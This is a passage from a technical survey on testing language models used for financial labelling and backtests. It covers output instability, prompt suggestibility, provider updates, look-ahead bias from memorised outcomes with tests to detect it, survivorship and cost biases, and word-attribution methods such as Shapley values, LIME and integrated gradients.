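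The rewording must be neutral, without the framing effects covered earlier or any hint about the answer. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, had AI agents search simulated market data for a way to forecast returns. Claude Opus 5.5 concluded in 61% of cases that it could beat a simple average when the prompt said earlier research had found a real signal, and in 32% when the prompt said success was very unlikely. An analyst might reasonably give some weight to earlier research too, so this result shows suggestibility more than instability.

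### Silent updates by the provider

A provider can change a model without changing its name. Liu could access two OpenAI models only under undated names, so he reran his original prompts alongside the new ones in case the models had changed. On data with no signal, the two models originally claimed to find one in 16% and 44% of cases, compared with 20% and 41% in the reruns. The difference between his old and new prompts was far larger than these changes, so an update was unlikely to explain it.

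Logging the model name returned with each answer helps, but the name doesn't always identify the version. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) records the requested and returned names for six services, and the request for "mistral-large-latest" returned that same name. Faults in the provider's software can also change the answers even when the model hasn't changed. Khatchadourian and Franco mention a fault at Anthropic in 2025 that caused anomalies in Claude's output only at certain batch sizes.

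A better test is to run a fixed set of texts every day and compare the labels with a stored reference. Suppose about six of 300 labels (2%) differ from the reference on a normal day. If the texts flip independently, chance would produce 14 or more differences on at most about one day in 300, so 14 is a sensible threshold for an alarm. The tester should also track the signed bias score, because ten changes that all go from neutral to positive may matter more than 14 that cancel out.

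Switching models can change the results even if both models are good. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used models from several providers to measure properties of earnings calls, then ran the same statistical analysis on each set of measurements. Results based on sentiment were fairly stable across models, but those based on how specific the language was were statistically significant only with the OpenAI and Mistral models.

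### Repeated runs on finance tasks

Wang and Wang ran three OpenAI models 50 times on each of several finance tasks, at temperature zero and with a different seed each time. They spread the runs over 50 days so their results would include the effect of any unannounced model updates. For labels, they report kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For numbers, they report the average difference between two runs.

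| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence look forward? | Kappa | 0.93 | 0.97 | not tested |
| Central bank statements, five classes | Kappa | 0.91 | 0.86 | not tested |
| Answers to analysts' questions | Difference in length | 14.9% | 8.2% | not tested |
| Forecast of future earnings | Difference in amount | 9.9% | 6.2% | 2.1% |

Sentiment labels were among the most stable outputs. Two runs of GPT-4o-mini disagreed on fewer than 2.5% of texts of each type. But it gave the same class in all 50 runs for only 56% of the sentences in central bank statements.

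Summarising a text before classifying it made the sentiment label less stable. When GPT-4o-mini summarised the management discussion in annual reports and FinBERT labelled the summaries, the labels from two runs agreed only 84% of the time. A firm that summarises filings before classifying them should measure the flip rate of the two steps together.

Khatchadourian and Franco applied a stricter standard, counting outputs as consistent only if their full text was identical. They ran five models 16 times per condition. At temperature zero, two small models (Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B) produced identical outputs in every run on all three tasks: answering questions about bank filings, writing client summaries and writing database queries. On the questions about filings, Llama 3.3 70B was consistent in 75% of runs, Mistral Medium in 56% and the larger GPT-OSS-120B in only 12.5%. The researchers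 recommend small models for regulated work. That may suit a firm that must reproduce every word for an auditor, but two differently worded answers can lead to the same trade. Sixteen identical runs are also weak evidence of perfect consistency, since the 95% confidence interval goes down to about 81%.

Newer models can still be unstable on harder tasks. In Liu's experiment, each agent analysed 40 of the simulated datasets three times and decided each time whether it could forecast returns. Two runs on the same data reached different conclusions 12% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra.

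### What voting can fix

Majority voting makes the label the model gives most often even more likely to be the final answer, as the earlier example of five runs showed. If each run is right with probability 0.8, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time. With only two labels, voting lowers the flip rate from 32% to 11%, but it takes five times as many runs.

But if the model misreads a text in 80% of runs, a majority vote over five runs is wrong 94% of the time, and a vote over 25 runs is wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

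Wang and Wang tested voting on PhraseBank sentences where at least 75% of the human labellers agreed but the model's 50 runs did not. Voting over a few runs raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 score from 0.75 to 0.84, but lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from 0.29 to below 0.23. The 0.29 score suggests that GPT-3.5-turbo usually misread these sentences, so voting made its mistakes more consistent. A firm should therefore test voting on correctly labelled sentences before using it.

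A model can give the same label on every run even when the label is wrong or the text is unclear. On sentences where human labellers disagreed, labels from repeated runs of Wang and Wang's models matched at least 96.8% of the time.

### What flips cost

Suppose a strategy has $5m to invest in 50 companies, and a model relabels the latest headline about each company every morning. As in the earlier example, the strategy takes a long or short position of $100,000 in each company, and trading costs 0.05% of the value traded. It holds no position in a company whose headline is labeled neutral.

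If there is no fresh news and the label probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the label moves between neutral and either positive or negative on 25.5% of mornings, which causes a $100,000 trade. On another 8% it moves between positive and negative, which causes a $200,000 trade. Trading therefore averages $41,500 per company per day, or about $2.1m for all 50 companies, which is 41.5% of the portfolio. Trading costs are about $1,040 a day, or $259,000 over a year of 250 trading days, which is 5.2% of the money invested.

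With a flip rate of 2% and only one-step changes, the yearly cost is $12,500, or 0.25%. The firm can avoid this cost by labelling each headline once and storing the result. But the stored label is still one random draw, and another draw might have led to a different trade.

A backtest can give a different result each time the model relabels the news. If ten sets of labels give Sharpe ratios that vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of the ten will be about 0.8 on average. Wang and Wang call picking the most favourable run "G-hacking". They consider the risk low for most finance tasks, partly because 97% of the conclusions in their simulated regressions held despite the variation between runs, but those regressions used the length of summaries, not trading signals. Kim found that measures from a single run can produce unstable estimates and spurious significance. A tester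 can check a particular strategy by repeating the backtest with several sets of labels and reporting the full range of results.

### When the model changes during the test

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) reports a live test run for Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV. Every month from April 2025 to January 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity scored the 35 stocks in the main Spanish index. The test used whichever version of each was available on the first day of the month, so the models changed over the ten months. Perplexity may also send each question to a different model, and it doesn't disclose which one.

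For each model and prompt, a portfolio bought the five stocks with the highest scores and shorted the five with the lowest. The averages across the four models were:

| Prompt | Monthly return above the index | Information ratio | Stocks with the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 0.06 | 55.4% |
| Detailed scoring method | 2.24% | 0.58 | 57.9% |
| Detailed method, with a person correcting errors | 3.04% | 0.68 | 57.1% |

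The information ratio is the average monthly return above the index divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The results in the last row are due to the person as much as to the models.

The study doesn't mention trading costs. The portfolios opened and closed every position each month, so if the long and short sides were each as large as the capital, a cost of 0.1% per position would reduce the monthly return by 0.2 percentage points. That is more than half of the return from the simple question, but only a small part of the returns from the other two.

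The researchers also list 22 kinds of reasoning failure, in four groups: retrieving data, interpreting it, calculating, and explaining or correcting the work. Several are forms of instability. One model gave a score of 0.75, then a different score when given an equivalent prompt. Another consulted dozens of sources for one question and only two for a comparable one. Other failures were plain errors, such as calculating a weighted score as 0.71 instead of 0.56, or treating a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign. The study gives no error rates, so the list shows testers what to look for but not how often to expect it.

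Results improved later in the test. DeepSeek's monthly return above the index, for example, rose from 0.64% to 3.2%. The researchers take the improvement as a sign that model updates helped, but the market also changed, and ten months is a short period. A firm can measure the effect of an update more directly by saving the documents the old version used and giving them to both versions before it switches.

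## Checking whether a backtest measures prediction or memory

When a new version of a model is tested on saved documents, its training data may include what happened next. It can then beat the old version on last year's news without being any better at reading news. The same problem affects every backtest on dates before the training cutoff.

### How the outcome gets into the training data

On 28 July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million loan from a US government agency to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. Its shares rose by roughly 318% the next day, and the press covered the story for months, describing the loan and the price jump together. If a model trained on those articles labels the loan headline "good" in a backtest, the label may partly reflect articles that no trader could have read on 28 July.

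In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) show how strong this kind of memory can be. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, which has a training cutoff of December 2023, only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the closing price went up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

In an experiment by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, cited in *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o recalled S&P 500 closing levels with an error below 1% for dates in its training period, but did much worse on later dates. According to Gao and colleagues, Lopez-Lira and colleagues also found that telling models to ignore later information didn't prevent recall.

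### A question with no news in it

The June 2026 version of Gao and colleagues' paper turns the Kodak question into a test for a whole backtest:

1. Run the forecasts exactly as in the backtest and turn each label into a number, such as +1, 0 or −1.
2. For each forecast, ask the model whether the outcome went up or down, giving only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the outcome. Let it answer "unknown".
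3. Check whether the direction the model recalls predicts the real outcome.
4. Check whether the forecasts work better where recall is stronger.
5. Repeat all of this on dates after the training cutoff, where recall should disappear.

The answers to the date-only question give a measure called Lookahead Propensity:

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

The value is near 1 when the model commits to a direction and near 0 when it answers "unknown". The probabilities come from the first token of the answer, so each of the three labels should be a single token. If the vendor doesn't supply probabilities, the tester can estimate them less precisely by randomly sampling many answers to the question and counting each label. The date must be that of the outcome, not the headline, so for Kodak it is 29 July.

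LAP can be high even when the model is wrong or doesn't lean strongly toward either direction. For example, with probabilities of 0.6 for "up", 0.3 for "down" and 0.1 for "unknown", LAP is 0.9. The check on the recalled direction therefore uses P(up) − P(down), which is 0.3 here.

The researchers applied the test to 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 about 1,587 American companies, with the next trading day's return as the outcome. LAP averaged 0.41 over the whole period and about 0.88 in 2020. For 2024, after the cutoff, no headline had a LAP above 0.0001. One would expect this drop if LAP reflects memory, but a model that had merely learned its cutoff date would also answer "unknown" for 2024.

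The recalled direction predicted returns even without a headline. In the half of cases with the highest LAP, an increase in P(up) − P(down) from 0 to 1 was associated with a next-day return 0.31 percentage points higher. There was no significant relationship in the other half. Recall was far from perfect even in the high-LAP half, since always remembering the right direction would have produced a difference of at least 0.8 percentage points, given how much these shares typically moved.

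### Whether the memory reaches the forecast

A model could remember an outcome and still base its label only on the headline. To find out, the researchers fitted this regression:

return = company effect + date effect + *a* × signal + *b* × LAP + *c* × (signal × LAP) + error

The company and date effects remove differences in average return between companies and between days. The number *a* is how much the expected return rises with one step of the signal, such as from neutral to good, when the model recalls nothing, and *c* is how much larger that rise is when LAP is 1. If the model uses only the headlines, its labels should predict returns about equally well whether or not it remembers the day, so *c* should be near zero. A positive *c* suggests look-ahead bias.

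Without the LAP terms, one step of the signal predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. With them, *a* was 0.141 and *c* was 0.162, which is 3.6 times its standard error (about 2 is the usual threshold for significance). The effect of one step is then

0.141 + 0.162 × LAP

in percentage points. For the earlier example of a $100,000 position that costs $100 to trade, this gives:

| Recall | LAP | Return per signal step | Gain on $100,000 | Gain after costs |
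|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.141% | $141 | $41 |
| Average | 0.414 | 0.208% | $208 | $108 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.829 | 0.275% | $275 | $175 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.303% | $303 | $203 |

Each standard deviation increase in LAP adds 0.067 percentage points to the effect, about a third of its average size. After costs, a one-step increase in the signal is worth about five times as much with complete recall as with none.

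The model's confidence in its label doesn't reveal this. When the regression also included the probability of the chosen label and that probability's interaction with the signal, *c* stayed at 0.163. Confidence and recall were separately related to how well the labels worked.

The second application used the first 1,000 words of each of 106,994 earnings-call transcripts from 2006 to 2020. The model rated, on a scale from −1 to +1, whether the company would cut or raise its capital expenditure (spending on assets such as buildings and machines). A rating one point higher predicted that this spending, as a share of the company's assets, would be 0.55 percentage points higher two quarters later. The average share was 2.6%.

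Here the model rarely gave a definite direction, with LAP averaging 0.028 and exceeding 0.5 in only 2.1% of cases. One of those cases was Amazon in the third quarter of 2020, when the company was rapidly adding warehouses and data centres. The model gave "up" a probability of 0.97. The effect of a one-point higher rating was 0.534 + 0.512 × LAP, or 0.548 at the average LAP and 1.046 at complete recall (LAP = 1). Raising LAP by one standard deviation added 0.065 percentage points, or 12% of the average effect, and the interaction was only just significant. Memory may therefore matter a great deal for a few heavily reported companies but barely change the overall result.

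### What the test leaves open

In both applications, the interaction was not significant after the cutoff. This is weaker evidence that memory caused the earlier interaction than the researchers take it to be, because LAP hardly varies after the cutoff and the regression can't estimate the interaction precisely. For headlines, multiplying the estimate by LAP's standard deviation in 2024 gives 0.058 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.054. The corresponding figure before the cutoff was 0.067, so the result is compatible with both no effect and the same effect as before.

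If the effect did persist, something other than memory would have to explain it, possibly publicity. The model is more likely to give a definite direction for companies and days with heavy news coverage, and share prices may also react more to each headline in those cases. In 2020, for example, recall was highest and prices were unusually volatile. A tester can check this by adding volatility and the amount of news coverage to the regression, each multiplied by the signal.

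The capital-expenditure test calls for similar caution. The recalled direction significantly predicted spending even in quarters after the cutoff, when the model could not have remembered that spending. For these quarters, the researchers compared companies with others in their industry rather than with their own past average, so the tiny probabilities may have reflected lasting differences between companies.

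The 0.141 figure is also not a reliable estimate of the signal's value without memory. In 2024, one step predicted a return 0.44 percentage points higher, about twice the average for 2012 to 2023. Something about the news or the market had changed the signal's value by more than the whole estimated effect of recall. The test can detect look-ahead bias but can't measure how much of a backtest's profit comes from it.

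An insignificant *c* before the cutoff also doesn't prove that a backtest is free of memorization. The sample may have too few headlines, or LAP may vary too little across companies to compare them. A model might also answer "unknown" to a bare question about a date but recall the outcome when the prompt includes the headline.

Very strong memory can hide from the test too. In the paper's mathematical model,

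forecast = what the news justifies + γ × LAP × surprise

where the surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much of the remembered surprise reaches the forecast. If *V* is the variance of the predictable part and *S* the variance of the surprise, the slope of outcomes on forecasts is

(*V* + γ × LAP × *S*) / (*V* + γ² × LAP² × *S*)

Suppose that *S* is 100 times *V*, as it might be for daily returns. With no recall, the slope is 1. With complete recall and a γ of 0.01, the slope is 1.98, which the test can detect. If γ is 1, the forecast equals the outcome and the slope is 1 again, so a model that copied its memories perfectly could pass if LAP were always either 0 or 1. The researchers exclude this case by assumption, and in practice the implausibly accurate forecasts would reveal the recall.

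### Hiding the company

Removing names from the text is easy and works with any model, but a model may still recognise the company from other details, such as a drug approval. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. The researchers removed names, tickers, people, dates and price moves from news about S&P 500 companies, then had models choose the right company from four of similar size in the same sector. They used decision models, which return probabilities for set questions instead of writing text. The commercial models chose correctly in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company gets. Laya, an open model, chose correctly in 32%.

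A model can recognise a company without remembering its share price. In an experiment by Dehkordi and colleagues, hiding company names made little difference. The rank correlation between one commercial model's forecasts and the day's price moves was 0.026 with the names hidden and 0.029 with them restored.

Hiding more details can do harm. Roy and colleagues cite a study of earnings calls by Wu and colleagues, where the information lost through anonymising often mattered more than the bias it removed. A firm can measure the effect on its own data by comparing accuracy with and without names on texts from after the training cutoff, whose outcomes the model can't have memorised. For earlier texts, Gao and colleagues recommend rerunning their test on the anonymised forecasts. If hiding the names worked, the forecasts should no longer do better where the model's recall is strong.

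### Testing only after the cutoff

Testing only on dates after the cutoff avoids the problem if the stated cutoff is correct. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points to models that gave specific information about events after their stated cutoffs. It also warns about systems that search for documents, because a page can keep its original date after someone edits it, and search engines rank old pages partly by how important they later turned out to be. A tester can ask the date-only question for each month around the stated cutoff to find where recall ends, and can use archived copies of documents instead of a live search.

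The main drawback of testing on data from after the model's training cutoff is that the period is short. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, so a ratio of 1 measured over one year could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from −1 to 3. Distinguishing a ratio of 1 from zero takes about four years of data. By then the firm will probably have replaced the model with one that has a later cutoff, and the test period will have to start over.

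*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* isn't a clean test of prediction, because it covers January to July 2026 and its decision models all came out that September or October. The developers of the commercial models haven't disclosed their training data, so those models may have learned from text about the months in the test. This risk remains even though the researchers took unusual care, keeping the test prices locked away until their analysis plan was final.

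The researchers also ran an ordinary language model on a sample of 2,000 events. Its stated cutoff was April 2024, before their data begin. Its information coefficient, the average daily rank correlation between forecasts and price moves, fell from 0.052 in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.001 in the 2026 test, where 0 means no skill. If the stated cutoff is right, memory can't explain the drop, because both periods came after it. The earlier result may have been luck, or the market may have changed. The coefficient for a version of Laya that the researchers had trained on financial news fell from 0.065 to 0.020.

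The study also shows that a backtest can mislead even when the models don't rely on memory. The models read the news at 9:15 a.m., shortly before the market opened. The commercial models' forecasts had an information coefficient of 0.074 to 0.077 with the move from the previous close to the opening price, but about zero with the move after that. A backtest that counts returns from the previous close would include the predicted move as profit, even though a trader who waits for the opening price would miss it. None of the strategies planned in advance made a convincing profit after costs.

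Dehkordi and colleagues have planned a cleaner test on news from 22 October 2026 onwards, after every model in the study was released, but hadn't yet run it when they published. They will compare the drop in the commercial models' results with the drop for simpler methods that can't have seen the test period. A larger drop for the commercial models would suggest that memory had helped them. A firm can require a similar forward test before it releases its own system.

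### Models trained only on older text

Another way to get a long test without look-ahead bias is to train a separate model for each year. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, built twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from about 100 billion tokens of web pages collected by its cutoff. A modern language model wrote the examples used to teach the models to follow instructions. This could have let in later knowledge, so the researchers kept only examples made up of content from a document of the right year plus simple connecting words.

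They tested the models on 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the clean version, each year's headlines went to the model from the year before. In the biased version, the 2024 model labelled all of them. For each day, a portfolio bought the shares with good news and shorted those with bad news. The researchers did the same with PIT, a series of larger models with yearly cutoffs from another group. The returns below are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per standard deviation of the signal:

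| Model series | Return, clean | Return, 2024 model | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT, 4 billion parameters | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |

Look-ahead bias therefore added at most 17% to DatedGPT's return and 14% to its Sharpe ratio. Some of the gain may have come from the 2024 model being a better model overall, since it also did somewhat better than the early models on general language tests. Yan and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely.

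The paper also reports a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. This is the extra return for each standard deviation of the difference between the biased and clean labels, in a regression that also includes the clean label. The premium does not isolate the effect of memory, because adding a second competent model's label would probably improve on one model's label even if neither model knew the future. To isolate memory, the researchers would have to compare the premium with that from a second clean model. The difference between 28.3 and 33.0 is a better guide to how much memory added.

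The Sharpe ratios don't appear to include trading costs. The clean portfolio earned an average of 0.73% a day. If it replaced all its positions daily, with long and short sides each as large as its capital, it would trade four times its capital a day. At the 0.05% cost used earlier, this would reduce the daily return by 0.2 percentage points and the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to about 2.3. That is still very high, but the greater cost of trading small or volatile shares would reduce it further.

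Roy and colleagues describe a similar finding by He and colleagues, who compared models trained on timestamped text with a much larger conventional model. The Sharpe ratios were comparable, so He and colleagues concluded that look-ahead bias was modest. When these models predict next-day returns from headlines, most of their performance therefore seems to come from the news itself. This may not be true of the largest current models, because larger models tend to memorise more.

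DatedGPT can serve as a reference, though few firms would want to trade with a model that small. If a firm's large model beats DatedGPT by a wide margin before the large model's cutoff but only slightly afterwards, memory is a likely reason for the earlier lead.

### Removing later knowledge while the model runs

Training a large model for every year would be far too expensive, so Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, correct an existing model's output instead. They train two small models, one on the information that the large model should forget and one on information it should keep. For every possible next token, the corrected logit is

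large model's logit + α × (logit of the "keep" model − logit of the "forget" model)

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that the large model gives "up" a logit of 3.0 and "down" 2.0. The "forget" model, which has read about the later rise, gives "up" 2.5, the "keep" model gives it 1.0, and the two agree on "down". With α at 1, the logit for "up" falls to 3.0 + 1.0 − 2.5 = 1.5, while "down" stays at 2.0, so the answer changes. A second version of the method simply bans the tokens on which the small models differ most.

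The researchers tried this on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found 41 large mergers that the model had memorized, then asked it which companies the buyer might acquire, as if it were the end of the year before the merger. The correction significantly reduced how often the model named the real target. The model's general ability declined only slightly, with its score on a broad knowledge test falling from 77.9% to 77.6% with the formula above and to 75.1% with the version that bans tokens.

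In another experiment, the researchers made the model forget reports from 2014 to 2016 and keep those from 2022 to 2024, which changed its choice of airline shares. They did this to reduce the influence of outdated impressions, whereas a backtest requires removing later knowledge. The paper contains no backtest of returns. Forgetting 41 known mergers is also much easier than forgetting everything that happened to thousands of companies after a given date.

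The method is fragile. If one small model predicts a company name at a certain point in the answer and the other predicts a ticker symbol, the correction reflects a difference in format, not knowledge. The method also needs the large model's logits for the whole vocabulary, which usually requires access to the weights. A firm that uses it should check with the date-only question that recall has fallen. The Sharpe ratios reported for steered models, which a later section covers, need the same check.

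### Filtering out signals that look memorised

Membership inference uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data, on the assumption that the model assigns higher probabilities to text it was trained on. Roy and colleagues used this to filter trading signals. Seven models, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, predicted the returns of 50 large American companies between 2019 and mid-2024. For each company and date, the filter kept only the signals from models that seemed less likely to have memorised the answer.

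The first version of the paper reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11, a 49% improvement. The second version withdraws this result. The researchers had charged trading costs to the comparison strategies but not to their own, and had treated dates about three weeks apart as consecutive trading days. The filter had removed nothing on 56.7% of the company-date pairs.

With the errors corrected and more dates added, the Sharpe ratio was 0.22 without a filter, 0.19 with the original filter and 0.37 with a repaired one. Leaving out the weakest model on every date gave 0.38, and holding all 50 shares gave 0.96. The researchers estimate they needed about 862 days of data to detect an effect of the size they observed, but they had 277, so a small benefit remains possible.

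The filter failed because the membership scores reflected general differences between the models rather than what each had memorized. The researchers tested whether the scores could identify which of the seven models had a given date in their training data. The raw scores seemed to do this very well, with an AUROC of up to 0.99. But the newer models, which had later cutoffs, also assigned higher probability to almost any text. When the researchers adjusted for each model's usual scores, the AUROC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, which is chance level.

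One model, TinyLlama, still seemed to show real detection, with an AUROC of 0.93 when tested separately. Memory should be easiest to detect close to the cutoff, where the texts before and after are otherwise similar, but within three months of it the AUROC was only 0.38. The high score had come from gradual changes in the text over the years.

These were small models, and a better score might work on larger ones. For now, a firm shouldn't rely on membership inference to decide which individual signals to trust. LAP avoids one of the problems because it uses a question about the outcome itself and doesn't use the cutoff date in its calculation. But Gao and colleagues designed it to test a whole set of forecasts, and their results don't show that it can filter single trades.

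### Other ways a backtest flatters a strategy

Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance, published from 2023 to 2025, for look-ahead bias and four other biases. Survivorship bias comes from testing only on companies that still exist, and cost bias comes from ignoring costs and delays. Narrative bias is a convincing story that the evidence doesn't support, and objective bias is a confident answer where the model should have admitted uncertainty. Only 26.8% of the papers acknowledged look-ahead bias and 1.2% acknowledged survivorship bias, and none of the five was mentioned in more than 28%. These figures don't show how many results are wrong, because a paper can avoid a bias without mentioning it. But readers of most of the papers can't tell whether anyone checked for these biases.

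Survivorship bias can be large. Suppose that 95 of 100 companies gain 10% in a year and the other five go bankrupt, wiping out their shareholders. An equal investment in all 100 returns 4.5%, but a backtest that uses the year-end list of companies shows 10%. Language models can make this worse, because failed companies get less news coverage and so appear less often in the training data and the test questions. The remedy is to use the list of companies as it stood on each simulated date and report how many later left the market.

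Besides trading fees, cost bias includes the cost of running a model that reasons at length and the effect of any price move before it finishes. In the headline example, a signal step at average recall was worth $108 after trading costs. If the price moves by 0.05% against the trade while the model is generating its answer, and running the model costs $5, $53 is left. At zero recall, the same trade loses $14. Kong and colleagues recommend measuring the delay under realistic conditions and simulating each trade at the price available when the answer arrives.

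## Tracing a label to words and model components

A backtest shows how a strategy would have performed, but not why the model gave a headline a particular label. When FinBERT labelled a report of a smaller loss as negative, researchers suspected that it was relying on single words. Feature attribution can test this by estimating how much each word contributed to the label. A tester with access to the model's activations can also look for the layers and attention heads that produced the label.

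### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are words and the winnings are the sentiment score. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, give the formula, which for word *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, n is the number of words in the text, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the score of a text containing only the words in S. The first bracket is a weight, the share of all orders of adding the words in which exactly the words in S come before word *i*. The second bracket is the change in the score when word *i* is added to S.

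Two words have only two orders, so each weight is ½. Suppose a model scores an empty text 0, "smaller" −0.1 and "loss" −0.6. It might score "smaller loss" +0.4 if it handles the phrase correctly, but −0.7 if it only adds the two words' scores.

| | Model that reads the phrase | Model that adds up words |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of "smaller" on its own | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Effect of "smaller" when "loss" is present | +1.0 | −0.1 |
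| Shapley value of "smaller" | +0.45 | −0.1 |
| Effect of "loss" on its own | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Effect of "loss" when "smaller" is present | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Shapley value of "loss" | −0.05 | −0.6 |

Each Shapley value is the average of the two effects above it, and the two values add up to the phrase's score. In the model that adds up words, each word has the same effect whether or not the other is present, which shows that the model relies on isolated words.

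The Shapley values alone can fail to show this. A model that always scores "smaller" +0.45 and "loss" −0.05 would have the same values as the model that scores the phrase as a whole, but would treat "smaller profit" as good news. The tester should also calculate the interaction, which is the score of the phrase minus the sum of the scores of its separate words. It is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.1 for the model that scores the phrase as a whole and zero for any model that only adds up word scores.

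The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of words, or 1,024 texts for a 10-word headline and over 33 million for a 25-word one. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, estimates the values from a sample of these subsets. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used an efficient version on financial tables and still needed about 440 model calls to explain one case with 21 features. At that rate, a firm would explain only selected headlines from its feed.

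Attributing a score to larger units also takes less computation. Iacovides, Hannibal and colleagues (2026), in *FinLLM-KG*, estimated attribution values for whole sentences in news articles. Their system also gives the model four facts from the company's latest annual filing. These have only 16 subsets, so the researchers could calculate the facts' values exactly. In their example, the facts moved the score from −0.866 to +0.790. The researchers instructed the model to use the background only as guidance, so a reviewer would want to examine such a large reversal, though the attribution can't show whether the new score is right.

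### What to put in place of a missing word

Deleting "narrows" from the earlier headline leaves "Quarterly loss to $40m from $70m". The model's training data probably contained few sentences like this, so its score may partly reflect the odd grammar. The empty text causes a similar problem, which Iacovides and colleagues handled by simply assigning it a score of zero.

Chen and Guo measure how much each word contributes to a sentiment score by replacing words with neutral ones. FinBERT scored a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings at 0.94 and the neutral version at −0.04. The method attributed 0.95 of the difference to "strong" and 0.05 to "earnings". When the sentence said "stable" instead of "strong", the method attributed 0.57 to "stable" and 0.34 to "earnings", because "stable" is good news mainly when it describes earnings.

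A word's attribution depends on what replaces it. Replacing "narrows" with "stays at" measures the effect of an improvement compared with no change, while replacing it with "widens" measures the whole difference between good and bad news.

A replacement that looks neutral may not be neutral to the model. Chen and Guo compared the same news of stable earnings for Amazon, which scored 0.61, and Coca-Cola, which scored 0.91. The Shapley values for Coca-Cola, 0.52 for "stable" and 0.61 for "earnings", add up to 1.13, which is 0.22 more than its score, so the version without news must have scored about −0.22. The researchers explain the gap between the companies by saying investors value steadiness more in a mature business. The gap could also be an effect of the company name, which swapping names measures. The Shapley values are consistent with both explanations.

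### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME repeatedly deletes random words from a text, records the model's score for each version and fits a formula in which each word adds a fixed amount. The fit gives more weight to versions closer to the original text. This assumes that words contribute independently near the original text. If LIME gave the four versions of "smaller loss" equal weight, it would find the same +0.45 and −0.05 as above, but its formula would give the full phrase a score of +0.125 instead of +0.4. Iacovides and colleagues chose Kernel SHAP because it uses a similar fit but makes the values add up to the score.

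Integrated gradients needs the model's weights. A gradient is how fast the score changes as one input number changes. The method moves in a straight line from the vectors of a neutral text, x′, to those of the real text, x, and averages the gradient along the way:

attribution of input *i* = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for *i* between x′ and x

A formula for the score shows why the method averages gradients. Suppose *s* and *l* go from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present). Then −0.1*s* − 0.6*l* + 1.1*sl* reproduces all four scores of the model that reads the phrase. At the full phrase, the gradient for "loss" is −0.6 + 1.1 = +0.5, which makes "loss" look like good news. Averaging the gradient along the line gives −0.6 + 0.55 = −0.05, the same as the Shapley value.

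The method assumes that the points along the line are meaningful inputs, but no word has a vector halfway between a blank and "loss", so the model never learned to process such a vector. Chen and Guo prefer Shapley values for text partly for this reason.

### Whether attributions find wrong labels

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model used, but many studies check only whether the attribution looks sensible. *FinAI-BERT* (2025) describes a classifier that finds sentences about AI in financial reports, and calls the classifier's predictions faithful because SHAP highlights words such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compares SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method on general sentiment, and judges faithfulness by whether the highlighted words plausibly influenced the prediction. A highlighted word can be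 plausible even when relying on it produces the wrong label, as with "loss" in "smaller loss".

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied a stricter test, but to 116 internal features of a model rather than to words. It changed the features while the model ran and compared the effects with the attributions. Larger attributions went with larger effects, but the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.28. The attributions did not reliably predict whether a feature would raise or lower the output. If the same is true of words, a tester should check the sign of an attribution by deleting or replacing the word before trusting it.

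Kirtac (2026), in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, ran such a check on financial news. FinBERT was right on 75.6% of articles with simple wording but only 68.1% of those with negation. Llama 3 was right on 81.2% and 78.1%, respectively. Kirtac calculated attributions for articles on which the models disagreed, then deleted phrases to see how the predictions changed. Deleting negations, contrasting clauses, statements about the company's outlook and changes in figures had the largest effects on the newer models. This suggests that those models use such phrases, but Kirtac doesn't report how many wrong labels the attributions would have exposed.

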